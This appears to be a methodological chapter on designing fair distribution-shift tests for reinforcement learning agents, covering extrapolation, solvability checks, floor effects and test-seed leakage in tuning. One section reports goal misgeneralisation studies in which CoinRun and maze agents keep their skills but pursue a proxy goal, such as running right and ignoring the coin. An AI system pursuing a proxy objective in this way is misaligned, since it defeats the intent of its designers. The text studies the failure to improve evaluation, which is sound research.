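It also matters whether the agent keeps learning after the change. Wibowo and colleagues use "non-stationary" for changes that happen during ongoing interaction, and the agents in their gridworld kept learning afterward. Their experiment therefore measures how well an agent relearns, which a zero-shot test does not.

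### How far from training

Kirk and colleagues illustrate distance from training with two settings, friction and gravity. In each training instance, either friction or gravity is 1, and the other is between 0.5 and 1.

A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, because the training set contains that case. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent trained on each value but never on both together. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, because both values are outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues also list friction 0.2 with gravity 0.5 as extrapolation, although only the friction value is outside the training range.

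The class of a test point depends on the training set. Here are three test points, classified under their training set and under two alternatives in which friction and gravity vary independently.

| Test point (friction, gravity) | One setting varies at a time, 0.5 to 1 | Both vary independently, 0.5 to 1 | Both vary independently, 0.8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation | Interpolation | Interpolation |
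| (0.5, 0.9) | Combinatorial interpolation | Interpolation | Extrapolation in friction |
| (0.2, 0.5) | Extrapolation in friction | Extrapolation in friction | Extrapolation in both |

A paper that reports only "tested at friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9" could therefore be describing any of the three classes.

Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as testing outside the training set but inside its convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains the whole set. This definition excludes one of their own examples, which has friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9. Those values add up to 1.4, but the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The definition based on whether each value was seen separately in training fits their examples and is easier to check.

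Some factors, such as colour scheme, have no order, so an unseen value cannot lie between two familiar ones and always counts as extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along ordered factors to be easiest, followed by new combinations of familiar unordered values, then extrapolation along ordered factors, and finally unseen unordered values. This ranking is their judgement, not a measurement. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to respond correctly to entirely unseen values without help such as prior knowledge or the ability to adapt during the test.

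For ordered factors, the designer can state how far a test value lies outside the training range as a share of that range's width. If an agent trained on friction from 0.5 to 1, a test at 0.2 is 0.3 below the range, or 60% of its width. However, shifting friction and gravity by the same share of their ranges may not make the test equally hard.

### Why a seed is not enough

If a game's generator accepts only a seed, nobody can place its levels in the table above. Levels with consecutive seeds may look nothing alike, and a higher seed does not mean a more extreme level. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, point out that Procgen's level numbers carry no information about what the levels contain. In the game leaper, for example, a user cannot ask for more lanes. Besides the level number, the main control is a choice between easy and hard, and some easy levels are harder than some hard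 ones.

Tan and colleagues rewrote the suite to expose more than 200 settings across its 16 games, including the agent's speed and the size of the map. Their version can also report the settings used in each episode, which a tester needs in order to sort results by condition. They did not define a standard test, and they warn that studies using different settings will be hard to compare.

The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* (ProcgenOOD) builds the split between training and test conditions into the generator. A user can withhold a chosen fraction of the player sprites, enemy sprites, backgrounds or platform difficulties during training. For ordered features, the "extrapolate" mode withholds the high end of the range and the "interpolate" mode withholds the middle. Fourteen of the 16 games support at least one of these options.

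The project's sample code withholds about half of the backgrounds during training, then tests on all of them. If the generator draws backgrounds evenly, about half of the test levels will have a familiar background. An agent that solves 90% of those levels and 50% of the levels with new backgrounds would score about 70% overall, which would hide much of its weakness on new backgrounds. The tester should score the two groups separately.

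### Regular and extreme ranges

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to separate interpolation from extrapolation. They made three versions of each of six control tasks. The default version kept the physical settings fixed, the "random" version drew each setting from a range around its default, and the extreme version drew each one from just outside that range. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, the default power was 0.90. The random version drew power from 0.70 to 1.10, and the extreme version drew it from 0.50 to 0.70 or from 1.10 to 1.30.

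The study compared two plain algorithms, A2C and PPO, on their own and combined with each of two schemes designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt to the environment it is in. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks, using results from simple networks without memory for every method except RL².

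| Algorithm | Trained and tested on default | Trained and tested on regular | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. EPOpt with PPO was an exception, with the best interpolation score and a better extrapolation score than plain PPO. The other three combinations did poorly even on the default task, so their low scores elsewhere mostly reflect how hard they were to train. The more useful finding is that plain algorithms trained on varied environments performed fairly well in new environments from the same range.

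The extrapolation column is the geometric mean of the success rates on three tests. Agents trained on the default version are tested on the regular and extreme versions, and agents trained on the regular version are tested on the extreme one. The regular version therefore counts as interpolation for some agents and extrapolation for others, as in the friction example.

The drop in performance under "extreme" conditions also varied widely. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, A2C succeeded 100% of the time at interpolation and 94% at extrapolation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO fell from 40% to 10%. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that agents trained on the default version would struggle in the regular one and fail in the extreme one. The drop for those agents was therefore partly built into the test, although the comparison between algorithms is still informative.

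### Rankings depend on the change

Newer benchmarks test more than the dynamics, and agents respond very differently depending on which component changes. Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah without noise, then added random noise at test time. With a standard deviation of 0.1, noise in the observations cut the return from 5,751 to 901, while noise in the actions cut it to 3,790. These results show that a good return under one kind of noise can't replace a test under the other, but they don't prove that observation noise is worse in general. Wibowo and colleagues, who tabulated the results, caution that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong disturbances.

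The ranking of methods can reverse too, depending on which condition the test changes. Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed zero-shot results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that learn from images. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, at the harder setting, the method PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time with new colours and 16% with a new camera view, while SGQN succeeded 32% and 51% of the time.

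Wibowo and colleagues trained agents with DQN, A2C and PPO in their own gridworld for 250 episodes, then changed one component and let the agents learn for 150 more. The table gives the average success rate over five training runs.

| Component changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 50 episodes before the change) | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Start state | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
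| Observation | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Execution of the policy | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Dynamics | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Reward | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

DQN did much better after the change in dynamics than after the change in observation, while for PPO it was the other way round. Results varied widely between runs, and several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Because the agents kept learning, these are not zero-shot scores. Wibowo and colleagues also report the drop in the first episode after each change, but they calculated success as a moving average over 50 episodes. A single episode can move such an average by at most 2 percentage points, so the small immediate drops are weak evidence of how a frozen agent would have done.

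### Mistakes in choosing the shift

Developers often vary friction, mass or lighting during training so that the agent learns to cope with a range of conditions, a practice known as domain randomisation. A tester may then set friction to 0.6 and report that the agent is robust to a slippery floor, even though training covered 0.5 to 1 and the agent has already practised in such conditions. Testing only at 0.6 does change the distribution, so the tester can technically call it "shifted", but the result doesn't show how the agent performs when friction is outside the training range.

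Robust Gymnasium's "in-training" setting raises the same issue, because the disturbance is present in both training and testing. Gu and colleagues used this setting for their experiments with changing gravity, wind and body shape. Those experiments therefore show how well agents learn under a disturbance, not how they handle an unfamiliar one. A reader can catch this mistake by comparing the test values with the training ranges. If a paper gives only the simulator's default values, the reader cannot tell whether the test values fell outside those ranges.

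Another mistake is to change several factors together and then guess which one caused the failure. Packer and colleagues' extreme version moves every setting out of range at once. Gu and colleagues change the distance to a door together with the height of its handle in one task, and an object's colour together with its position in another. ProcgenOOD's "all" option changes four features in the game CoinRun but only two in bigfish, so it is a different test in each game.

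It is better to change each factor alone and then all of them together. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time under training conditions, 80% with new friction, 80% with new gravity and 35% with both. If the two losses simply added up, the last figure would be 70%, so the combination accounts for another 35 points. With four factors, this approach takes six conditions (the unchanged one, four single changes and one joint change), while testing every combination takes 16.

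Changing several factors together, without also testing each one separately, makes sense if they change together in real use. For example, snow affects both a car's grip and its camera image, and a developer may mainly want to know how often the car fails in snow. But the developer will not be able to tell from this test whether the change in grip or the change in the camera image caused the failures.

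Two changes can hide each other. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera is mirrored, so it still sees "left" at the start 70% of the time. Someone who checked only those first observations would find no shift.

A researcher can also reach a misleading result by choosing the severity after seeing the scores. In RL-ViGen's tests on a simulated Unitree robot, SGQN had an average return of 332 and PIE-G 260 under the easier visual changes. Under the harder changes, SGQN scored 131 and PIE-G 224. A researcher who ran both levels and published only one could make either method look better.

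Test levels may have been chosen to favor the new method if a paper reports only one level without giving a reason, or uses an odd value, such as friction 0.37, at which the new method still works and its rival fails. The designer should fix the levels before running any of the agents under comparison. The levels can come from measurements of the place where the agent will work, or from a pilot with an agent outside the comparison. The report should include every level tested.

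### A specimen specification

A hypothetical test could check whether a HalfCheetah robot trained on Packer and colleagues' regular ranges can still walk when its joints are stiffer than any in training.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Training conditions | Power 0.70 to 1.10, torso density 750 to 1250 and joint friction 0.5 to 1.1, each drawn independently and uniformly |
| Agent | Weights frozen; no information about the friction setting; any memory starts empty in each episode |
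| What changes | Dynamics, through joint friction alone |
| What stays the same | Start states, observations, execution and reward; power and density still come from their training ranges |
| When it changes | Static: friction takes its new value before the first step and keeps it throughout |
| How far | Extrapolation in one factor: friction 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which are 17%, 33% and 50% of the training range's width beyond its upper end |
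| Comparison | The same start states, power and density values, with friction drawn from 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Score | Share of episodes in which the robot walks 20 metres, reported separately for each friction level |
| Solvability | Before the test, a reference policy must show that 20 metres is achievable at each level |
| Fixed in advance | Friction levels, test seeds and number of episodes, recorded before any agent in the comparison runs at friction above 1.1 |

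## Checking that the changed environment is a fair test

An agent may score badly in a changed environment for reasons that have little to do with its training. The new task may be harder or even impossible for any agent, or it may depend on a fact the agent had no way to find out. A tester has to check for these causes before calling the agent fragile.

### One policy that is best everywhere

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, proposed that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Image classification usually satisfies this principle, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog when its brightness changes. Changing the background textures in a game like CoinRun also satisfies it, because the best move from any position stays the same.

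A hidden change in physics can violate the principle. Irpan and Song consider simulated robots that observe only their joint positions and velocities, in environments with different gravity. A single velocity reading gives no information about acceleration, so a policy that responds only to the current observation can't distinguish strong gravity from weak and has to act the same way in both, even where the best actions differ.

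Suppose a 1 kg drone has to hover at a set height and observes only its height and vertical speed. It needs 9.8 newtons of thrust on Earth and 3.7 on Mars. When the drone is motionless at the right height, its observation is the same on both planets, so no policy based on that observation alone can give the correct thrust on both.

With memory, the drone can work out the gravity. If it applies 5 newtons for a tenth of a second, its speed changes by (5 − 9.8) × 0.1 = −0.48 m/s on Earth and by (5 − 3.7) × 0.1 = +0.13 m/s on Mars. Dividing the change by 0.1 and subtracting the result from 5 gives the gravity, 9.8 or 3.7, which is also the thrust it needs in newtons.

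Besides giving the policy memory, the designer can add the gravity setting to the observation. Irpan and Song describe an intermediate remedy, in which the policy receives the true setting during training and a second network estimates it from recent states and actions at test time. Their general rule is that the policy must receive all the information needed to predict the best action. Memory does not fully satisfy this rule, because the drone spends its first moments measuring gravity, while a drone built for Mars would hover at once. That delay could matter a great deal where an early mistake is fatal.

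*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) sketches a proof of the general case. If two environments have the same states and actions, either one policy is optimal in both, or the best actions differ in some state that the agent can reach in both. In the second case, a policy that sees only the state cannot be optimal in both environments, but one that also receives the context can.

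They then measured the loss on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, with 64 pole lengths that the agent could not observe. They compared one general agent with 64 specialists, each trained on a single length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of learning 64 tasks at once.

Benjamins and colleagues found that revealing the hidden setting to the agent helped in some cases but not others. A simulated walker learned faster and ended with a higher score when the viscosity of its surroundings was added to its observations. On Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright, revealing the rod's length made no meaningful difference to the mean score, and the agent that wasn't given the length did far better on some lengths. Providing the information makes a good score possible, but the agent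 still has to learn to use it.

### Tests from a different distribution

Irpan and Song limit their argument to training and test environments drawn from the same distribution, but part of it also applies to shifted tests. If the best actions in two environments conflict and the agent can't tell the environments apart, no policy can be optimal in both.

But even if one policy is optimal in both the training and test environments, the agent may have no way to learn it from training. Suppose the drone receives gravity as an input, trains on values from 3 to 10, and is then tested at 24.8, the gravity of Jupiter. The same policy, producing thrust equal to the drone's weight, is optimal at every value. A network that fits this relationship between 3 and 10 may still output almost anything at 24.8, so passing the test depends on whether it happens to extrapolate correctly.

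The problem can arise even without a shift. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) showed that training on a limited number of conditions makes an environment effectively partially observed, even if the agent sees its full state. The agent's training experience may be consistent with several environments, so it doesn't determine which one the agent is in. Irpan and Song likewise point out that, even when their principle holds, a policy with the best possible training return may not be the best overall.

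The principle is therefore a check on whether a perfect score is possible. For a shifted test, the tester should also explain how the agent could have found the right behaviour, for example from a pattern in the training range, from prior knowledge, or by adapting during the episode.

### Accepting a policy that copes

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning often don't require a policy that is optimal in each environment. They look for one that does best on average, or in the worst case, when the agent can't identify its conditions. Suppose the best possible return is 100 under weak gravity and 60 under strong gravity, and the agent can't observe which applies. It has three policies to choose from:

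| Policy | Return under weak gravity | Return under strong gravity | Average return | Worst return | Largest shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 65 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 62.5 | 45 | 20 |

Policy A has the best average, B the best worst case, and C the smallest shortfall. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used the last criterion in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. The shortfall, called regret, is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return there. If a test includes an impossible level where every policy scores zero, and no level gives a negative return, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so worst-case return can't rank them. Every policy's regret on the impossible level is also zero, so a ranking by regret depends only on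 the other levels.

Irpan and Song concede that a robust policy may be enough in practice, but they object that it complicates the theory of generalisation. When each environment has a different best policy, the policy that maximises return on a small training sample may suit that sample and differ from the policy the designer wants.

A tester can reasonably use the robust approach as long as the agents being compared receive the same information. The report should also name the criterion. In the example, treating returns of 100 and 60 as attainable together would be misleading, because no available policy achieves both.

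### Separating difficulty from novelty

The first use of a reference policy is to check that the changed environment can be solved. Benjamins and colleagues varied the physics of Pendulum and warned that extreme settings could make the task impossible even for an optimal agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used some test mazes that were unsolvable, but they could calculate the best return for each maze exactly with a graph algorithm. In a physics simulator, a planner or a trained agent can show that a level is solvable by solving it, but its failure would not prove the level impossible. For tasks on real robots, a person may have to review each changed scene.

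The second use is to find out how much of a lower score comes from a harder environment. Suppose a method trained on environment A scores 80 on A and 50 on B, while the same method trained on B scores 65 on B. Write R(X → Y) for the score on Y after training on X. Then

R(A → A) − R(A → B) = [R(A → A) − R(B → B)] + [R(B → B) − R(A → B)]

80 − 50 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 50).

Of the 30 points lost, 15 reflect B's difficulty and 15 reflect a failure to transfer. Both versions need the same amount of training and tuning, and the B-trained version must be tested on instances of B that it did not train on. "Difficulty" here means difficulty for this method with this amount of training. A planner might score 90 on B, well above the B-trained version's 65.

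The raw drop can also understate the failure to transfer. In Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiment, the Searchformer-trained network solved 56.2% of Searchformer mazes and 40.8% of Wilson mazes, a drop of only 15.4 points. A network trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of them, so Wilson mazes were 23.7 points easier to learn, and the failure to transfer was 39.1 points.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of supervised-learning datasets, uses the same reasoning. In one task, a model trained on photographs of European wheat fields must find wheat heads in North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so comparing the model's scores on the two regions would not separate the effect of harder photographs from the effect of unfamiliar ones. There was too little North American data to train a separate model, so the researchers trained one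 on a mixture from both regions. It scored 63.3% on the North American photographs, versus 49.6% for the model trained only on European ones.

Training one agent on both A and B is also a practical way to check whether optimal behavior stays the same. If the agent does well on both, the two environments can't conflict much. If it does badly, they may conflict, or the agent may have needed a larger network or more training.

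Agents trained in a different environment sometimes outscore agents trained in the test environment itself. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built simple versions of the Atari games PacMan, Pong and Breakout and calculated the probability of every transition. They then added random noise to these probabilities, so that a ghost, for example, could occasionally make a normally impossible move. They also tried more meaningful changes, such as ghosts that teleport. Across 60 variants, they compared agents trained in the altered game with agents trained in the ordinary game and then tested in the altered one.

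In several variants across all three games, the agents moved into the altered game scored higher than those trained in it. The results are averages over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes with Q-learning or SARSA, which in their basic form store a value for each state-action pair in a table. The moved agents tended to do as well or better when both groups had explored similar pairs during training, while the agents trained in the altered game tended to score higher when the groups had explored different ones. Bono and colleagues also report results with DQN but leave open how far their conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning.

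Such a result makes the last bracket in the formula above negative. If the moved agent scores 70 on B and the agent trained there scores 65, the "failure to transfer" is −5 points. An agent trained on B could in principle have learned the same policy as the moved one, so with enough training it should score at least 70, and B's limit may be higher still.

The score after training on B is therefore an estimate of the attainable score, and a tester can improve it by trying several references and using the best. If the method in the first example scored 72 on B after training on both environments, failure to transfer would account for at least 22 of the 30 lost points, instead of 15.

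### Scores near the floor

Low scores make it much harder to check that a changed environment is a fair test. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which only a hidden rule changes. The agent sees a ring of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At each step it flips one cell, and then every cell updates at once according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns an output to each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are 256 possible rules, known as elementary cellular automata. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. The rule stays fixed during an episode, and the agent can't observe it directly.

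Pan trained seven kinds of agent on one set of rules and tested them on 30 others, with 20 training seeds for each kind. He also tested an agent that starts with a list of candidate rules, updates the probability of each after every step, and chooses flips that should bring the cells closer to 0 or reveal more about the rule. The table compares this agent with three of the seven.

| Agent | Success on training rules | Success on held-out rules | Share of success lost |
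|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on altered copies of its observations | 8.2% | 5.6% | 32% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 4.2% | 40% |
| DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and practises in it | 6.2% | 3.6% | 42% |
| Belief-tracking agent | 27.3% | 20.2% | 26% |

These scores show a floor effect, which occurs when results are too close to the minimum to fall much. The belief-tracking agent lost about 7 percentage points and PPO less than 3, but PPO's success rate was only 7% to begin with. The belief-tracking agent is the most fragile of the four by points lost, but the least fragile by the share of its original success lost.

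For comparison, Pan used a planner that knows the true rule. At each step it simulates 512 random sequences of eight flips and makes the first flip of the best one. It succeeded in 18.7% of episodes. The belief-tracking agent did better on the held-out rules, even though it had to infer them. This is possible because the planner looks only eight steps ahead and tests a small sample of plans. The highest achievable success rate may therefore be much higher than the planner's.

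Training on 20 seeds makes it unlikely that the drop is an accident of a few training runs, but it doesn't explain the drop. The difficulty of the held-out rules may partly explain it, because 22 of the 30 are chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns that are hard to control. This imbalance came from an automatic procedure that selected a diverse set of rules. In a separate run with one episode per held-out rule, the planner solved 1 of 2 stable rules, 1 of 6 periodic rules and none of the 22 chaotic ones.

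A difference in the mix of rules could produce a drop of this size by itself. Suppose an agent solves 20% of episodes under non-chaotic rules and none under chaotic ones, whether or not it trained on the rule. If 60% of the training rules were chaotic, it would score 8.0% on them. On the held-out set, where 22 of the 30 rules are chaotic, it would score 5.3%. It would lose 2.7 points without any failure to transfer, about as much as the agents in the experiment lost. The 60% is invented, so the calculation doesn't show that this happened. A reader would need each agent's scores by rule type on both sets to rule it out.

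The reference score is uncertain too. A separate run of the planner succeeded in 2 of 30 episodes (6.7%), and Pan attributes the difference from 18.7% to the different mix of episodes. The best DQN variant's 5.6% is 30% of the higher figure but 84% of the lower one, and thirty episodes are too few to decide between the two planner rates. Scores for agents trained on the test rules would help to separate the difficulty of those rules from their novelty, but that row in the paper's table of reference scores is empty.

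Chaotic rules may be solvable even when the planner fails on them. In a smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps, the planner solved two chaotic rules in 10% and 5% of episodes. PEARL-DQN, an agent that infers the rule from recent transitions, solved them in 95% and 94% of episodes after training on each rule alone.

Some of the low scores come from weak learning, not from the shift. Under rule 204, every cell keeps its value, so an agent can win by flipping each 1 to 0, which takes at most 32 steps. Two DQN variants trained on this rule alone still had success rates of about 0%. Under rule 0, every cell becomes 0 after the first step, so any policy wins. One such rule among the 30 would add 3.3 points to every agent's score, which is most of the weakest agents' total. Under rule 255, every cell becomes 1, so no policy can win. Pan reports that every rule in a 16-cell sweep was solvable,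 but that sweep can't have included rule 255 with the same goal.

The agents also differ in the information they can use. An agent that responds only to the current cells can't identify the rule, just as the drone without memory can't identify gravity. Remembering one step would often reveal most of the rule, because 32 varied cells contain most of the eight patterns. But PEARL-DQN did no better than plain DQN in the main 32-cell test, so missing information wasn't the only obstacle.

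The experiment shows that these agents, with this amount of training, succeed less often on this set of held-out rules. It is much weaker evidence that they do so because the rules are unfamiliar. Reporting a random policy's score, breaking down results by rule type and training agents on the held-out rules would make the cause easier to identify.

### When training does not settle the goal

CoinRun with a moved coin satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality because the coin is visible and a policy that fetches it is optimal wherever it lies. But in training the coin is always at the far right, so running to the right works just as well there.

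Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the ordinary game and then placed the coin at random. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. To find out whether the agents were heading for the end wall or just moving right, they made the wall passable. The agents kept going all 114 times they reached it.

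The success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent is ignoring the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success. But a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on its path. *CoinRun* suggests that the 3.63-point difference may reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

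One view is that the agents failed. The designers specified the reward correctly, since only the coin earned points, and the agents scored poorly on that reward when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats CoinRun as a case where a correct specification was not enough to produce the right goal.

On the opposing view, the test was underspecified because training never showed which goal was right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies there. It shows that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues accept that CoinRun is underspecified, and that the agent will go wrong if its built-in preferences don't match the designer's intention.

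Their second maze experiment makes this objection clearer. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and found that a different training seed could change the preference. A preference that changes with the seed reflects chance in training more than anything the designer taught.

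What is to blame for a failure depends largely on whether any training levels separated the two goals. If none did, the agent had no evidence that running to the right was wrong, and the test mainly shows its default preference. If some did, there is more reason to blame the agent or its training method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of such levels in a maze where a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in one corner. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels.

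This happens because rare exceptions barely lower the average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may well settle on it. Agents trained with methods that prioritised high-regret levels learned to find the cheese even at 1%. The training levels therefore contained the necessary evidence, but the standard method failed to use it.

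CoinRun agents learned to pursue the coin with much less variation in training than a full range of coin positions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents ignored a moved coin far less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch it from anywhere. The original failure is therefore poor evidence that such agents can't learn to pursue a coin.

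On either view, the moved-coin test shows what the trained agent does when two rules that always led to the same actions in training lead to different ones. Anyone who plans to use the agent where the coin may move needs to know this. The tester should report how often the agent collects the coin, how often it reaches the end without it, and how often it dies or gets stuck. The tester should also report the score of a policy that ignores the coin and the proportion of training levels in which the coin was not at the far right.

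## Keeping test seeds out of tuning and model selection

A developer can inflate the score on a fair test without training on it. Suppose a developer trains an agent at 30 different learning rates, runs all 30 versions on the held-out mazes and publishes the best result. The developer used the test mazes to choose which version to publish, even though none of the versions trained on them. That makes them tuning mazes, and the developer needs new ones to measure how well the agent does on mazes that played no part in building it.

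The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses instead of the network learning it. Other choices leak in the same way. A developer can stop training where the test score peaks, keep the checkpoint that did best on the test, or keep the image augmentation that helped most with new colours. With an agent built on a language model, the developer may rewrite the prompt after reading the failed test episodes, which give away far more than a score does. (Test material in the model's pretraining data is a separate leak.)

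### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each test score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is about the error from 100 episodes for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. The top checkpoint is then simply the luckiest one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the best checkpoint looks

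1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points

better than it is. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates.

| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |
| 200 | 8.2 points |

If the developer tests the chosen checkpoint again on new seeds, the expected score drops back to its true value.

Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score tends to yield a better agent. If the true success rates also vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 will score about 7.9 points above the average, and about half of that lead will reflect a higher true success rate. It makes sense to keep the top checkpoint, but publishing the score used to select it would overstate its performance.

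In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a simulated humanoid robot doing household tasks. They ran about 20 checkpoints from each training run for 100 episodes each, then compared the best one with the mean of the last five. Over nine tasks, the best checkpoint led by an average of 5.5 points for the method Diffusion Policy and 13.6 points for another, DEAS. Some of this is real decline late in training. On closing a dishwasher, DEAS peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%. Without that task, its average gap would be 6.6 points.

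On the plate-moving task, the ranking of methods depends on how checkpoints are selected. A third method, ACT, leads Diffusion Policy by 70.0% to 67.3% on best checkpoints but trails it by 60.1% to 61.7% on the last five. The 9.9-point gap between ACT's two scores is close to the 9.1 points that luck alone would produce among 20 equally good checkpoints. On the task of reaching with either hand, luck would produce a gap of 7.4 points, but the actual gap is only 2.7. The checkpoints were all tested on the same 100 object placements, so their errors were not independent, and the early checkpoints may never have been good enough to be selected. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of how large the effect of luck could be, and subtracting its result from a published score would not be a valid correction.

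Some researchers disclose the problem without removing it. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a robot study, started from 181 candidate checkpoints and chose one by its success on the four evaluation tasks. The paper states that its error intervals do not correct for this choice, so the chosen checkpoint's score is probably somewhat too high.

### Tuned seeds against unseen seeds

In reinforcement learning, luck can add far more than 3 points to a score, because the same settings can produce a good agent with one training seed and a useless one with the next. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) compares three automatic tuning methods, each with a budget of ten full training runs. The methods were used to tune PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, and SAC on Pendulum. They were random search;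 DEHB, which tries many settings in short runs and continues the promising ones; and PB2, which adjusts the settings of a group of agents while they train.

Eimer and colleagues had each method choose settings by their average result on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, then tested those settings on ten unseen seeds (the paper's main text gives five). These are training seeds, so the experiment is about the effect of lucky training runs, not familiar levels. The table gives the cost on Acrobot, where lower is better.

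| Tuning seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, unseen seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

When DEHB tuned on one seed, its agents' penalty rose from about 71 on that seed to about 341 on unseen seeds. Acrobot gives one penalty point per step and ends an episode at 500, so many of the agents trained on the unseen seeds must have learned very little. DEHB looked slightly better than random search on the tuning seed but did much worse on the unseen ones.

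Extra tuning seeds helped only sometimes. On Acrobot, random search improved with three seeds, while DEHB got worse with three and again with five. On Pendulum, random search scored 168, 159, 398 and 150 on unseen seeds (lower is better) with 1, 3, 5 and 10 tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder. Results varied widely between repetitions (DEHB's mean of 341 had a standard deviation of 183), so they don't establish the ideal number of tuning seeds, though Eimer and colleagues still recommend at least five.

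DEHB had the best average rank in the paper's larger experiments on simulated robots and Procgen games, so the Acrobot result doesn't reflect its performance in general. Those experiments again found large gaps between results on tuning seeds and unseen seeds. In one case, on the Procgen game bigfish, PB2 did about five times worse on the unseen seeds.

Eimer and colleagues also warn against reporting a new method on its tuning seeds and the baseline on test seeds, which is easy to do by accident. On Acrobot, PPO tuned with DEHB scored 71 on its tuning seeds and 341 on test seeds (lower is better), so this comparison would show an improvement even if the new method and the baseline were the same.

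### A procedure with three pools

Their recipe for tuning and testing has seven steps:

1. Define a training set and a test set, covering both the environment variations and every source of randomness.
2. List all the hyperparameters likely to matter and the range to search for each.
3. Choose a tuning method.
4. Set its budget.
5. Choose the score to optimise, averaged over enough episodes to be reliable.
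6. Tune on the training set with several tuning seeds.
7. Run the chosen settings on the test set with separate test seeds, and report the result.

The baselines go through the same steps with the same budget. Eimer and colleagues prefer retuning a baseline to reusing published settings when a researcher can't find out how those settings were chosen.

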